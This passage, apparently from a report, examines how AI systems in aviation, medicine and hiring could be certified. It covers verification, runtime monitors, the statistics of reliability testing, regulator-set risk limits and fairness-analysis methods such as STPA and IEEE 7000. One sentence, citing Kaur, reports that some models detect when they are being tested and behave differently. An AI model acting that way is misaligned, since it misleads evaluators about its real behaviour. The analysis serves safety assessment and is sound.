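However, the guarantee applies only to the grid points. Real aircraft fly between them, and the system rounds each situation to the nearest point. The HCAS grid has directions only every nine degrees, so the rounding can be wrong by up to 4.5 degrees, or about 2,000 feet sideways for an aircraft 25,000 feet away. The original tables blend the scores of neighbouring points to reduce such errors. An earlier safety net, from 2021, proved agreement across whole regions between points, but only for one moment in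 the encounter and for fixed speeds.

"Correct" also means only that the system agrees with the table. If the table contains bad advice, the safety net will reproduce it exactly.

The memory saving is less impressive than it looks because the researchers compare their results with the 4 gigabytes needed for ACAS X, while the simplified systems cover far fewer situations. HCAS, for example, assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. A plain list of the best advice at every grid point, at one byte each, would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. It would give the same answers as the safety nets in less space and without a neural network.

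A network might be worthwhile for the full system, ACAS Xu, which Christensen and colleagues estimate would have about 1.2 billion situations for each network, over 20,000 times as many as HCAS. But they would have to check all of them, and they don't yet know how long the list of exceptions would be. They present the work as a demonstration of the method, and it is convincing for problems where someone already knows the right answer to every case. That excludes the runway camera, because nobody can list every picture it might take.

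### Monitoring a network in flight

For a system like the runway camera, engineers can add a runtime monitor, a separate program that checks the network's output during the flight and switches to a simpler backup if the output looks wrong. The monitor might compare the runway position from the camera with the position from satellite navigation and an airport map. If the two differ by more than a set distance, it would reject the camera's estimate and signal the pilots to abandon the landing.

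The monitor and the backup can be conventional software, so developers can certify them under DO-178C. Developers don't have to explain the network or prove anything about it, as long as they can show that the monitor catches the network's dangerous mistakes in time and that the backup is safe.

The FAA lists several open research questions about this approach, including why a manufacturer would not use the backup all the time if it is good enough to guarantee safety. The runway example suggests an answer. Abandoning the landing is usually safe, but an aircraft that always did so would never land. The backup needs to be safe for long enough to deal with the problem, and the network does the useful work the rest of the time.

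It is more difficult to show that the monitor catches enough mistakes. Suppose the network gives a dangerously wrong position once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of these errors. If the two are independent, a dangerous error gets through at a rate of:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

This would just meet the limit for a hazardous failure condition, but not for a catastrophic one. The calculation has the same weakness as the one for the two elevator computers. If the monitor used a second camera, fog could cause errors in both at once, and the true rate could be much higher. Satellite navigation is a better choice because fog doesn't affect it, but an error in the airport map could still affect both systems if the developers had used the same map to label the network's training pictures. Engineers would have to look for shared causes of failure in the training data as well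 as in the aircraft.

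## How much testing would show that an AI system is safe enough?

Nobody can trace a neural network's weights to written requirements, but engineers can run the network many times and count its mistakes. It takes a few thousand trials to show that a system fails in fewer than one use in 1,000. Showing that it meets aviation's limit for catastrophic failures would take hundreds of thousands of years of testing.

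### The basic calculation

Suppose a system fails in a proportion d of its uses. The chance that it gets through one trial is 1 − d, so the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − d)ⁿ. Testers choose n so that a system as bad as d would have only a small chance, a, of passing. For small values of d, this gives:

n ≈ ln(1/a) ÷ d

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For 95% confidence, a is 0.05 and ln(1/0.05) is about 3, so testers need about 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000 trials with no failures to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. "95% confidence" means that a system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher would pass such a test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a system that passes has a 95% chance of being safe.

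If the limit is a rate per hour, the formula uses hours instead of trials. The table applies it to aviation's limits at 99% confidence.

| Worst effect of a failure | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one aircraft flying nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 4,600 | 6 months |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 460,000 | 53 years |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 46 million | 5,300 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 4.6 billion | 525,000 years |

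A system that just meets its failure-rate limit will probably fail the test. Even a system that fails half as often as the limit allows has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. Testers can plan to allow one failure, but then they need about 4,700 trials for the same confidence.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the same calculation to eight collections of prompts that developers use to test language models. If a model gives harmful answers 1% of the time, testers need at least 299 prompts to keep its chance of passing below 5%. Seven of the eight collections are that large. If the rate is 0.1%, testers need 2,995 prompts, but the largest collection has 2,100. Kaur concludes that these tests are informative about common failures but not about rare, catastrophic ones.

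### Why testing cannot reach aviation's limits

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that it is impractical to test conventional software long enough to establish the reliability that life-critical systems need. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years.

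Computers are much cheaper now, so a company could run a million simulated copies of a runway-finding network at once, cutting the testing time from 525,000 years to about six months. But at ten pictures a second, the same 4.6 billion hours of flight would require about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ pictures, each with a known correct answer. A simulator would have to generate them, so the result would depend on whether the simulator reproduced the rare conditions in which the network fails.

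Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as testing goes on, because testers tend to find the faults that cause failures most often first. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the example of a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, its estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold.

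Testers could also divide the claim into parts and check each one separately. To support a figure of one dangerous error in 10,000 hours for the runway camera with 99% confidence, they would have to run its network for 46,000 hours without a dangerous error. To support a figure of one missed error in 1,000 for the runtime monitor with the same confidence, they would have to show that it caught 4,600 errors in a row. However, neither test would justify assuming that the network and the monitor fail independently.

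Butler and Finelli show how misleading it can be to assume that programs fail independently. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and are independent, they should fail together once in ten billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, engineers could test them for 100 years and probably never see it happen. The paper describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than independent programs would. Neural networks trained on the same pictures could also share mistakes.

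Littlewood and Strigini also considered how much confidence in a system before testing can add to test results. If an observer knows only that a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, they should give it only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. To expect a million failure-free hours after such a short test, the observer must have had strong reasons to expect them before the test.

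A developer's record is unlikely to supply reasons that strong. If a development method has succeeded in all ten projects that used it, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will succeed again is (10 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2), or about 92%.

These limits also apply to conventional software, which is why aviation regulators rely on development assurance instead. No certified flight software has provided the kind of demonstration that a regulator might demand from a neural network.

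### What the calculation assumes

Three thousand failure-free trials support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000 only if the trials resemble real use, each one is independent, the system stays the same, and testers recognise every failure. AI systems pose problems for all four assumptions.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) uses an invented program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs to show why trials should be realistic. A tester who uses 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures will measure an accuracy of 94%, while a tester who uses 100 cat pictures and 900 dog pictures will measure 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7%. Either tester could have obtained this figure by weighting the results to match that ratio.

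Wiesbrock proposes doing this for complex systems, such as automatic trains, by estimating how often each kind of situation occurs in the operational design domain. Even rough estimates are better than none, but the frequency of the rarest situations is the hardest to estimate, and those situations may be the most dangerous. Weighting also can't account for situations nobody thought to include.

Trials are often less independent than they look. If 3,000 pictures come from video of ten landings, the test may be closer to ten trials than to 3,000, because the same runway and weather appear in hundreds of pictures. Kaur makes a similar point about prompts written from templates. If each template produces 25 prompts and the results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of prompts is the actual number divided by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4, so 3,000 prompts provide about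 as much information as 880 independent ones.

Developers also change AI systems often. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an attempted repair can introduce a new fault, possibly worse than the old one, so earlier failure-free hours may not apply to the repaired system. Suppose a company replaces its model every month and runs 100 copies of each version continuously. If none of them fails, the company has 73,000 hours of evidence about that version, enough to show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in about 24,000 hours. To make a stronger claim, the company has to update the model less often or run more copies.

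Finally, someone has to know when the system is wrong. If reviewers miss half of all failures at random, testers need twice as many trials, but no number of trials will reveal a type of failure that reviewers never recognise. The hospital program that ranks emergency patients, for example, might produce a dangerous ranking that no one notices until a patient's condition worsens hours later. Kaur adds that some models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

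### Levy and Perl's proposal

Levy and Perl presented a statistical approach to certifying AI in April 2026. They argue that laws such as the EU's AI Act require developers to control risk without stating how much risk is acceptable or how to measure it. Their proposed certification has two stages:

1. A public authority sets the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs it applies to, such as camera pictures with up to a certain amount of glare.
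2. The developer uses a statistical method to calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate. The system receives a certificate only if this bound is within the authority's limit.

The developer can't choose a convenient limit after seeing the results, and an outside body can repeat the test without access to the model's weights. After a significant update, the developer has to test the system again.

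For the second stage, Levy and Perl use a method called RoMA, short for Robustness Measurement and Assessment. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, designed it to estimate rare failures from far fewer samples than direct counting would need. It starts with one picture that the network classifies correctly:

1. The tester makes many copies of the picture, typically 1,000, each with small random changes.
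2. The tester runs the network on every copy and records the highest confidence score it gives to any wrong label.
3. A statistical test checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, the tester applies a mathematical transformation and checks again. If that fails too, the method gives no result.
4. The tester uses the curve to calculate how often the score of a wrong label would exceed a threshold, such as 60%.

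In one example, the scores had an average of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, and about 4% of a normal distribution lies above it. The method therefore estimates that about 4% of small random changes would make the network confidently wrong about this picture. Wrong answers with confidence below 60% don't count as failures, because the designers expect a safety-critical system to warn its operator when its confidence is low.

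An extension called gRoMA repeats this for many pictures in a category, such as pedestrians, and averages the results. It then calculates a margin of error using Hoeffding's inequality, a mathematical limit on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average.

### Does the method work?

RoMA needs few samples because it assumes that the bell curve continues far beyond the observed scores. On a normal distribution, a probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to about six standard deviations above the average, but the highest of 1,000 samples is usually only a little over three. The samples therefore provide almost no information about scores as extreme as six.

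If one altered picture in a million triggers a confident mistake that the bell curve does not predict, a set of 1,000 copies has a 0.1% chance of including such a picture. The scores would almost always pass the statistical check, and the estimated failure rate could be far too low. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and lead to an unsafe system being certified.

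Before the transformation, the scores often don't follow a normal distribution. Levy and Katz found that they did for fewer than 13% of 10,000 test pictures. With the transformation, the method produced a result in 82% of cases in one experiment and 90% in another. For cases where the method fails, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of inputs until the scores fit, or checking every input if there are few enough. Narrowing the range is honest if the certificate lists the excluded conditions, but those conditions could be the ones where people most need the system to work.

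The evidence for RoMA's accuracy comes from networks that fail very often. Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, compared it with Exact Count, a slow method that calculates the failure rate exactly. On six small artificial networks with failure rates between about 11% and 95%, the two methods differed by no more than one percentage point. That is good agreement for those networks, but one percentage point is ten million times as large as a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. They also tried networks for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones, but had no exact results for comparison because Exact Count didn't finish within 24 hours.

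A more basic problem is that gRoMA examines only pictures that the network already classifies correctly. The network tested in *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) misclassified 6.3% of its ordinary test pictures, yet its robustness scores ranged from 99.52% to 99.91%. These scores are useful for measuring how well correct answers withstand small changes, but they don't measure the network's overall success rate. If a braking system never recognises a pedestrian in a wheelchair, gRoMA will leave those pictures out of its scores.

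Levy and Perl also set their example limit per hour, while RoMA estimates failures per input. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour. If each picture independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a failure, the hourly rate would be:

36,000 × 10⁻⁹ = 3.6 × 10⁻⁵

This is 36,000 times the limit. The true conversion is more complicated, because real pictures are not independent and a braking system might fail only after several wrong pictures in a row. Butler and Finelli give a formula for the simple case, but Levy and Perl's example compares the two rates directly.

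Hoeffding's inequality makes the amount of testing much worse. For results between 0 and 1, a margin of error of t requires about ln(1/a) ÷ 2t² samples. With a margin of 10⁻⁹ and 99% confidence, this is:

4.6 ÷ (2 × 10⁻¹⁸) = 2.3 × 10¹⁸

Using Hoeffding's inequality with a margin of 10⁻⁹, a computer that processed a million pictures a second would need about 73,000 years to finish the test. The developer would do better to count failures directly, which would take 4.6 billion trials if none failed. The 2023 gRoMA experiment used 100 pictures per category and a margin of 5%, which is 50 million times as large. Levy and Perl accept that the inequality is very conservative and could lead developers to abandon systems that are safe enough.

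They illustrate the whole procedure with an automatic braking system for cars, dividing its permitted risk among glare, lens damage and electronic noise according to how often each occurs. They don't report results from an actual network, so the example shows how a certification might proceed but not that any system could pass. As in Boeing's calculation for MCAS, a doubtful estimate of how often a condition occurs could make the limit much too easy to meet.

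Levy and Perl list further limits. Industry has not adopted RoMA or gRoMA, and the certificate doesn't cover deliberate attacks, fairness, explanations or situations outside the approved range. An authority could also choose a range that leaves out the real hazards.

The two-stage structure doesn't depend on RoMA, though. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, a developer could instead count failures in a few thousand realistic trials. A regulator could adopt this simpler version now for systems where that failure rate is tolerable, and outsiders would find it easier to understand and repeat.

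### Who decides what is safe enough?

Once an authority has set a limit and defined what counts as a failure, a good test can settle whether there is enough evidence that a system meets the limit, but not whether the limit is acceptable. Suppose the hospital program places one patient in 1,000 dangerously low, and the hospitals that use it treat 100,000 emergency patients a year. About 100 patients a year would be at risk, and more testing couldn't establish whether that is too many.

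The answer depends partly on what would happen without the program. If nurses working alone make the same mistake with 300 patients a year, refusing to use the program could cause more harm than allowing it. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar argument about robotic surgery, where even a moderately reliable machine might reduce the present risk. But the 100 patients affected by the program's mistakes may not be among the 300, and some people might reasonably object to being put at risk so that others are safer.

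Mathematics can make such judgements explicit. Kaur shows how to calculate how much evidence a regulator needs, based on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. Suppose the regulator considers it 100 times worse, and initially thinks the model's failure rate is equally likely to be one in 1,000 uses or one in 2,000. It should then require about 9,200 failure-free trials before accepting that the lower rate applies. The regulator still has to choose the figure of 100, which is a moral judgement about other people's safety.

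Developers have an interest in making these choices themselves. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes an example in which an organisation sets its own risk threshold of 0.25, estimates its system's risk at 0.18 and concludes that the system is acceptable. The example doesn't justify the threshold. Anyone disputing the conclusion would need to know what harm a score of 0.25 represents and who would suffer it.

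Levy and Perl want authorities to set limits publicly, after deliberation, and record their reasons so that affected people can challenge them. They compare these limits to speed limits, which balance mobility against road deaths. Aviation could base its figures on an existing accident rate. Many uses of AI have no comparable record, so authorities would have to start with less evidence and revise their limits as they learned more. Levy and Perl do not specify how an authority should reach its decision.

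A program can also meet a single overall limit while exposing some people to much more risk than others. The hospital program could fail for 1 in 200 patients who speak little of the local language and 1 in 2,000 of everyone else. If the first group makes up a tenth of patients, the overall rate is just under 1 in 1,000, so the program meets the limit even though it is ten times as likely to fail for that group as for other patients. An authority that considers this unacceptable has to set a limit for each group, and testers then need about 3,000 failure-free trials in each group.

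## Can fairness and other values become engineering requirements?

A tester can check whether a program fails equally often for two groups of people, but equal failure rates are only one definition of fairness. Other definitions are just as precise, and a system usually can't satisfy all of them at once. Engineers can write a requirement for fairness only after someone has decided which kind of unfairness matters most.

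### A hiring example

Suppose a company uses a program to choose which job applicants to interview. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants, of whom 50 are qualified in group A and 30 in group B. The program selects 80% of the qualified applicants in each group (its true-positive rate) and 20% of the unqualified ones (its false-positive rate).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 30 |
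| Qualified and selected | 50 × 0.8 = 40 | 30 × 0.8 = 24 |
| Unqualified and selected | 50 × 0.2 = 10 | 70 × 0.2 = 14 |
| Total selected | 50 | 38 |
| Qualified share of those selected | 80% | 63% |
| Qualified share of those rejected | 20% | 10% |

A qualified applicant has the same chance in either group, and so does an unqualified one. Many people would call that fair.

However, the tool selects 50% of group A and 38% of group B, a ratio of 0.76. Under the four-fifths guideline, a rule of thumb US agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. New York City makes employers publish such ratios for some hiring tools.

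The tool's recommendations are also less reliable for group B. Interviewers will find that 80% of the people selected from group A are qualified, but only 63% of those from group B, and may start to doubt everyone from group B. People in group A could also complain, because a fifth of those the tool rejected from their group were qualified, about twice the share in group B.

### Why the measures conflict

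Better engineering would not remove the conflict. If p is the share of a group's applicants who are qualified, then among the people the tool selects:

qualified ÷ unqualified = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [true-positive rate ÷ false-positive rate]

For group A this is (50 ÷ 50) × (80 ÷ 20) = 4, or four qualified people for each unqualified one, so 80% of those selected are qualified. For group B it is (30 ÷ 70) × (80 ÷ 20) ≈ 1.7, or 63%. With equal error rates, the last part of the formula is the same for both groups, so the results must differ whenever p differs, unless the tool never selects an unqualified applicant.

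Selection rates follow a similar rule:

selection rate = false-positive rate + p × (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

If the error rates are equal across groups but p differs, the selection rates can match only when the true-positive rate equals the false-positive rate. The tool would then be useless, because it would pick qualified and unqualified people at the same rate.

Alexandra Chouldechova and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues separately published proofs of this kind of conflict in 2016 and 2017, during a dispute over software that US courts used to predict reoffending. The conflict appears whenever the predicted outcome is more common in one group than the other, apart from special cases like those above. Even a perfect hiring tool would select 50 people from group A and 30 from group B, a ratio of 0.6, which is further below the guideline than the imperfect tool's ratio.

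Some fairness measures can hold at the same time. If the company selected 30 people from each group, and 24 in each group were qualified, the selection rates would be equal and the recommendations equally reliable. But a qualified person in group A would then have a 48% chance of selection, compared with 80% in group B.

The company could also select two more people from group B, which would raise the ratio to 0.8. But if the groups were races or sexes, it couldn't lower group B's passing score to do this, because US law forbids different cutoff scores by race or sex in employment tests.

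All these figures depend on the company's data correctly identifying who is "qualified". If the data came from managers' past ratings, and those managers underrated people from group B, the true share of qualified applicants in that group may be well above 30%, and the tool's real error rates may not be equal. The job advertisement could also have discouraged good candidates in group B from applying. Fairness measures won't reveal either problem, so engineers need a way to search the whole hiring process for sources of harm.

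### FMEA: checking each part

One candidate is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which aircraft engineers use to work forwards from a failing component to its effects. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual steps. Analysts list what each part of a system has to do and how it could fail. They then score each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe its effect would be, how often its cause is likely to occur, and how likely it is to escape detection. They multiply the three scores and deal with the highest-scoring failures first.

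The part of the hiring tool that reads employment dates from CVs might mistake a year of parental leave for a lack of experience. Analysts might score the severity as 7, the frequency as 5 and the difficulty of detection as 9, since companies rarely learn that someone they rejected would have done well. Multiplying the scores gives 315 out of a possible 1,000. The developers could then test the tool on pairs of CVs that differ only in a gap for parental leave.

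Multiplying the scores can mislead. A disastrous failure scored 10, 2 and 2 gets 40, while a moderate one scored 4, 4 and 4 gets 64. Another limitation is that FMEA suits harms that begin when a part fails. Even if the part that reads dates works perfectly, the company could still treat people unfairly because its recruiters never look past the first page of the tool's ranking.

### STPA: checking who controls what

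System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a newer method by the safety engineers Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, covers harms that arise even when every part works. The 737 MAX crashes nearly fit this description because, although a sensor gave false readings, MCAS responded to them as its developers had specified. Analysts using STPA look for inadequate control by people as well as machines.

They begin by listing losses. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, who adapted STPA for AI, explain that a loss can be a violation of anything the people involved value. It can therefore be a loss of privacy or creativity as well as a death. For the hiring tool, an analysis of one social harm might go like this:

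1. Loss: qualified people miss a fair chance of a job because of the group they belong to.
2. Hazard, meaning a state of the system that could lead to the loss: the company rejects qualified applicants from group B without anyone reading their applications.
3. Control structure: developers adjust the tool, managers set targets for recruiters, and recruiters use the tool's ranking to decide whom to invite. Managers later see how the new employees perform, but nobody hears anything more about the people the company rejected.
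4. Unsafe control actions: analysts take each decision in the control structure, such as inviting someone to an interview, and ask how it could lead to the hazard or make it worse.

| How inviting applicants could go wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The recruiter doesn't invite someone | A qualified applicant has a low rank, so the recruiter never opens the application |
| The recruiter invites the wrong person | A manager's friend takes an interview slot without going through the ranking |
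| The timing is wrong | The recruiter fills every slot before applicants can correct mistakes in how the tool read their CVs |
| The recruiter stops too soon | The recruiter invites the first 20 people on the list and ignores the rest |

Analysts then work out why a recruiter might do these things. The recruiter may believe that a low rank means low ability, when the tool has only learned to imitate past managers, or may distrust the ranking but have 400 applications to read by Friday. In either case the company won't discover the mistake, because it gets no information about rejected applicants.

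This suggests a requirement that two recruiters who can't see the rankings read a random sample of applications from each group every month, including rejected ones. The company would have to suspend the tool if it had missed too many qualified people. Someone still has to define "too many". If the company limits the share of rejected applicants who are qualified, the tool in the example looks worse for group A, at 20% against 10% for the other group. If it limits the share of qualified applicants who are rejected, the two groups are equal at 20%. STPA shows the company where it needs a check, but not which measure of fairness to use.

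### What practitioners thought

Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies in the summer of 2022 to find out whether these methods would suit AI companies. All the participants worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, as researchers, advisers, managers or engineers. The interviewer spent about five minutes explaining each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA. Participants then discussed how they would apply each method to a system they had assessed.

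They strongly agreed that both methods would give structure to their work, which varied from one project to the next and had no agreed definition of risk. They liked that STPA starts with people and what those people could lose. FMEA seemed more familiar, but it gave them no systematic way to think about how people and the system interact.

Their doubts were mostly practical. It is hard to list a large model's functions because nobody can see where one ends and another begins. Likelihood is also hard to score, and one researcher said you may not know whether a social harm is 10% or 90% likely. Others asked how the methods would work for a system with no defined use. Product teams are rewarded for launching products, so participants expected resistance to anything slow, and one product manager thought companies would need to hire a new type of person. Several wanted concrete evidence that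 STPA worked before they tried it.

These were first impressions from people without training in safety engineering, most of them at large companies in North America. The interviews are better evidence of the obstacles to using these methods than of how well the methods work.

### A drug-risk score already in use

In *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues provided some of the missing evidence. They applied STPA to the scores that many US doctors and pharmacists consult before supplying opioids and similar drugs. A high score is supposed to mean that a patient is more likely to misuse them. The researchers found that 27 of the 51 programmes run by the states and the District of Columbia relied heavily on a machine-learning score.

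The team of five machine-learning researchers, a sociologist and an STPA expert listed more than 30 possible losses and later reduced these to five groups. Besides death and injury, the groups covered unequal treatment, damage to reputation or work, worse healthcare, and pressure on patients to break the law.

A single wrong score can lead to several of these losses. If the score for a patient in severe pain is too high, the doctor may refuse a prescription or stop seeing the patient. The patient might then buy drugs illegally, with nobody to check the dose, and take an overdose, which is what the score was meant to prevent.

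The team also found that states wanted the programmes to reduce addiction and overdose deaths, but the score was designed to reduce drug diversion, meaning the illegal sale or misuse of prescription drugs. After states adopted the programmes, diversion and opioid prescribing fell, but overdose deaths rose. This is consistent with the team's concern but doesn't show that the scores caused any deaths, because illegal fentanyl was spreading in the same period.

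Earlier research on models built from similar data had found high error rates. Among the 1% of patients rated most dangerous, only 11% were true positives, and that group included only 37% of the patients the model was supposed to find.

Jatho and colleagues had no access to a real scoring system and worked from manuals, legal documents and published research. They say they found the mismatch in the first steps of STPA, while earlier researchers had needed much more work to find it, but Jatho and colleagues already had that earlier research to draw on. The study shows that STPA can organise known problems and trace them to particular decisions. Showing that analysts can use STPA to discover such problems would require a trial with people who didn't already know about them.

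### A test on real hiring processes

Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, came closer to such a trial. They examined hiring at a European machinery manufacturer with about 2,000 employees and at a school of a Swiss university. Their method is simpler than STPA. Analysts map the hiring process, look for ways each step could be unfair, and rate each hazard by its impact and likelihood.

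Two analysts worked separately and then compared their results. Together they found 15 hazards at the manufacturer, only 7 of which were on both lists, and 14 at the school, only 6 of which were on both. Either analyst working alone would have missed between two and six hazards in each organisation, and a third might well have found more.

Only four of the 29 hazards involved AI. One was that applicants might gain an unfair advantage by practising with the same language model the school uses to write interview questions. Most of the others were older problems, such as managers who write a job description to suit a favourite candidate, or reviewers who get tired and judge later applications differently. A company that tested only its software for fairness would overlook nearly all of them.

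The three human resources staff who reviewed the results accepted most of the hazards, with corrections. The university staff rejected the claim that nobody oversaw the process, because one of them already did. They also noted that unfair treatment could occur in informal arrangements that the analysts' diagram left out. The manufacturer's representative agreed that a CV's layout could influence reviewers, but refused to introduce a standard application form because it would feel impersonal.

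The study gives some support to the idea that engineers can look for unfairness the way they look for physical dangers. It does not show that anyone's hiring became fairer, and Broccia and colleagues deferred the question of whether different experts would rate the same hazard the same way.

### Value-based engineering

Hazard analysis concentrates on what could go wrong, while IEEE 7000, a standard published in 2021, also covers the good that a system could do. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000™* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) explains the method behind the standard. Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that wrote it.

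A project team meets a wide range of people the system could affect. Together they ask what good or harm the system would do if many people used it, how it would shape its users' character over time, and which personal principles it might threaten. These questions come from utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics. The team groups the answers under core values, adds anything missing that it finds in the law or the philosophical literature, and asks the organisation's leaders and representatives of those affected to rank the values.

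The method discourages teams from starting with a published list of principles. In one exercise, students assessed a system that tracked older customers inside a fashion shop. Those who had read a list that included privacy named it as the main ethical issue. Others visited the shop without reading the list and learned that the customers cared most about getting help quickly. Privacy still matters under the standard, because leaders have to consider laws and existing ethical guidelines when they rank the values.

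The team next turns each value into what the standard calls an ethical value requirement. For example, privacy includes informed consent, so the team might require that users can consent easily after reading information a layperson can understand. The team can add a threshold for testers to check, such as a minimum share of laypeople who can correctly explain what they agreed to. It then considers what could prevent the system from meeting the requirement and designs controls against each threat. In a document called a value register, the team links every control to the value it protects, much as flight software developers link code to requirements.

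Some of these requirements apply to the organisation instead of the software. For example, a button that calls a shop assistant helps only if the shop employs enough assistants.

Most of the evidence comes from people who developed the method. In one of four early case studies reported in *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020), students identified 54 ways a telemedicine start-up's service could violate people's values and 63 ways it could promote them. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, said the method would change 80–85% of how a team designs a system, and that he would use it again. Spiekermann and Winkler also report that it uncovers ten times as many possible harms as ordinary development. These results suggest that the method produces many ideas, but some may be trivial, and the results don't show that the finished products treated anyone better.

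The telemedicine case also revealed a limit, because the company had already settled its business purpose and its managers were reluctant to change it. An employer that has already bought a hiring tool may be just as reluctant. Ranking the values wouldn't solve the employer's main problem, which is choosing between equal error rates and equal selection rates. Both are versions of fairness, so ranking fairness first wouldn't settle the choice.

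### The PRAISE argument

*A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to consider such conflicts together. Its template, PRAISE, extends the assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence, from safety to ethics. The template's main claim is that using a particular system for a particular purpose is ethically acceptable, which the paper defines to mean that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it.

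The template uses the four principles of medical ethics:

- Beneficence: the team lists who benefits from the system and gives evidence of how much.
- Non-maleficence: the team does the same for the risks to each group, including risks to privacy and mental health.
- Respect for human autonomy: the team identifies anyone whom the system could manipulate, mislead or prevent from taking control.
- Justice: the team combines these results and asks whether the distribution of benefits, risks and limits on autonomy is fair.

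Transparency has a supporting role, because outsiders can't judge any of these claims without information about the system and the team's decisions.

Porter and colleagues illustrate the justice argument with an imaginary robot taxi service. No group should bear only risks, so pedestrians who never ride in the taxis should get some benefit, such as safer streets. Taxi drivers who lose work might receive retraining. If the team can't correct such an imbalance, it should not deploy the service. The team must also check that the service doesn't deepen existing inequalities, for example because disabled people can't use it. Finally, specialists and representatives of the people affected adjust the plan until everyone can accept it without an unreasonable sacrifice.

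The result can depend on how the team divides people into groups. In the hiring example, applicants as a whole might benefit from faster decisions. But the ten qualified people whom the tool rejects from group A and the six from group B are harmed and may not benefit at all. A team that treats all applicants as one group could miss this harm.

Porter and colleagues also reply to Munn's objections to AI principles. PRAISE answers the objection that principles are meaningless by requiring teams to define their terms and giving them a place to argue about trade-offs. It is a weaker answer to the objection that principles are toothless, because nobody has to use PRAISE. It also leaves out responsibility, which Porter and colleagues reserve for a separate argument, and sets no thresholds for harms such as invasion of privacy.

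Others have since developed related methods. *Fair by design* (2024) uses assurance cases to justify claims about fairness alone. *E-LENS* (2025) combines an assurance case with lists of ethical losses and hazards, using transparency as its example. Kim and Kuehnert (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, built a prototype for outside assessors that includes interview questions, a chart of who is responsible at each stage and a report template based on business accounting. In early tests it worked in different organisations and identified problems specific to their systems. These designs are encouraging, but they lack the decades of routine use behind aviation's methods.

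### Does this turn moral disputes into technical ones?

A critic could say that all these methods let engineers hide moral decisions behind numbers and diagrams. In Broccia and colleagues' study, for example, the manufacturer's representative reasoned that if a job description requires an extrovert, then someone who isn't one is not qualified. An engineer could write that requirement precisely and test a hiring tool against it, but the test wouldn't show whether the job needs an extrovert. Under the researchers' method, analysts who consider a difference in treatment justified rate its impact as "none" and propose no remedy, so a single table entry can decide the moral question.

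Some questions also need answers before anyone writes requirements, including whether to automate a task at all. Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that classifies people by gender. FMEA or STPA might make the software slightly safer, but neither method would address the objection that nobody should automate gender classification.

In defence of these methods, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon argue that writing down the losses at the start lets others see and challenge any omission. They accept that analysts' own values affect the result and suggest using several analysts with different backgrounds. The hiring example supports their argument. If a company refuses to choose between measures of fairness, its tool will still select some people and reject others, and without a written requirement the outcome will depend on the developer's default settings.

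The defence is weaker if the company keeps its analysis private. A rejected applicant can't challenge a table of losses that only the company's engineers have seen. The company would need to publish which measure it chose and why, what the other measures showed, and who took part in the decision. It might say that it chose equal error rates and accepted a selection ratio of 0.76 because it wanted every qualified person to have the same chance. Applicants and regulators could then dispute that reason, provided someone had the authority to make the company change its decision.

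### How fairness differs from safety

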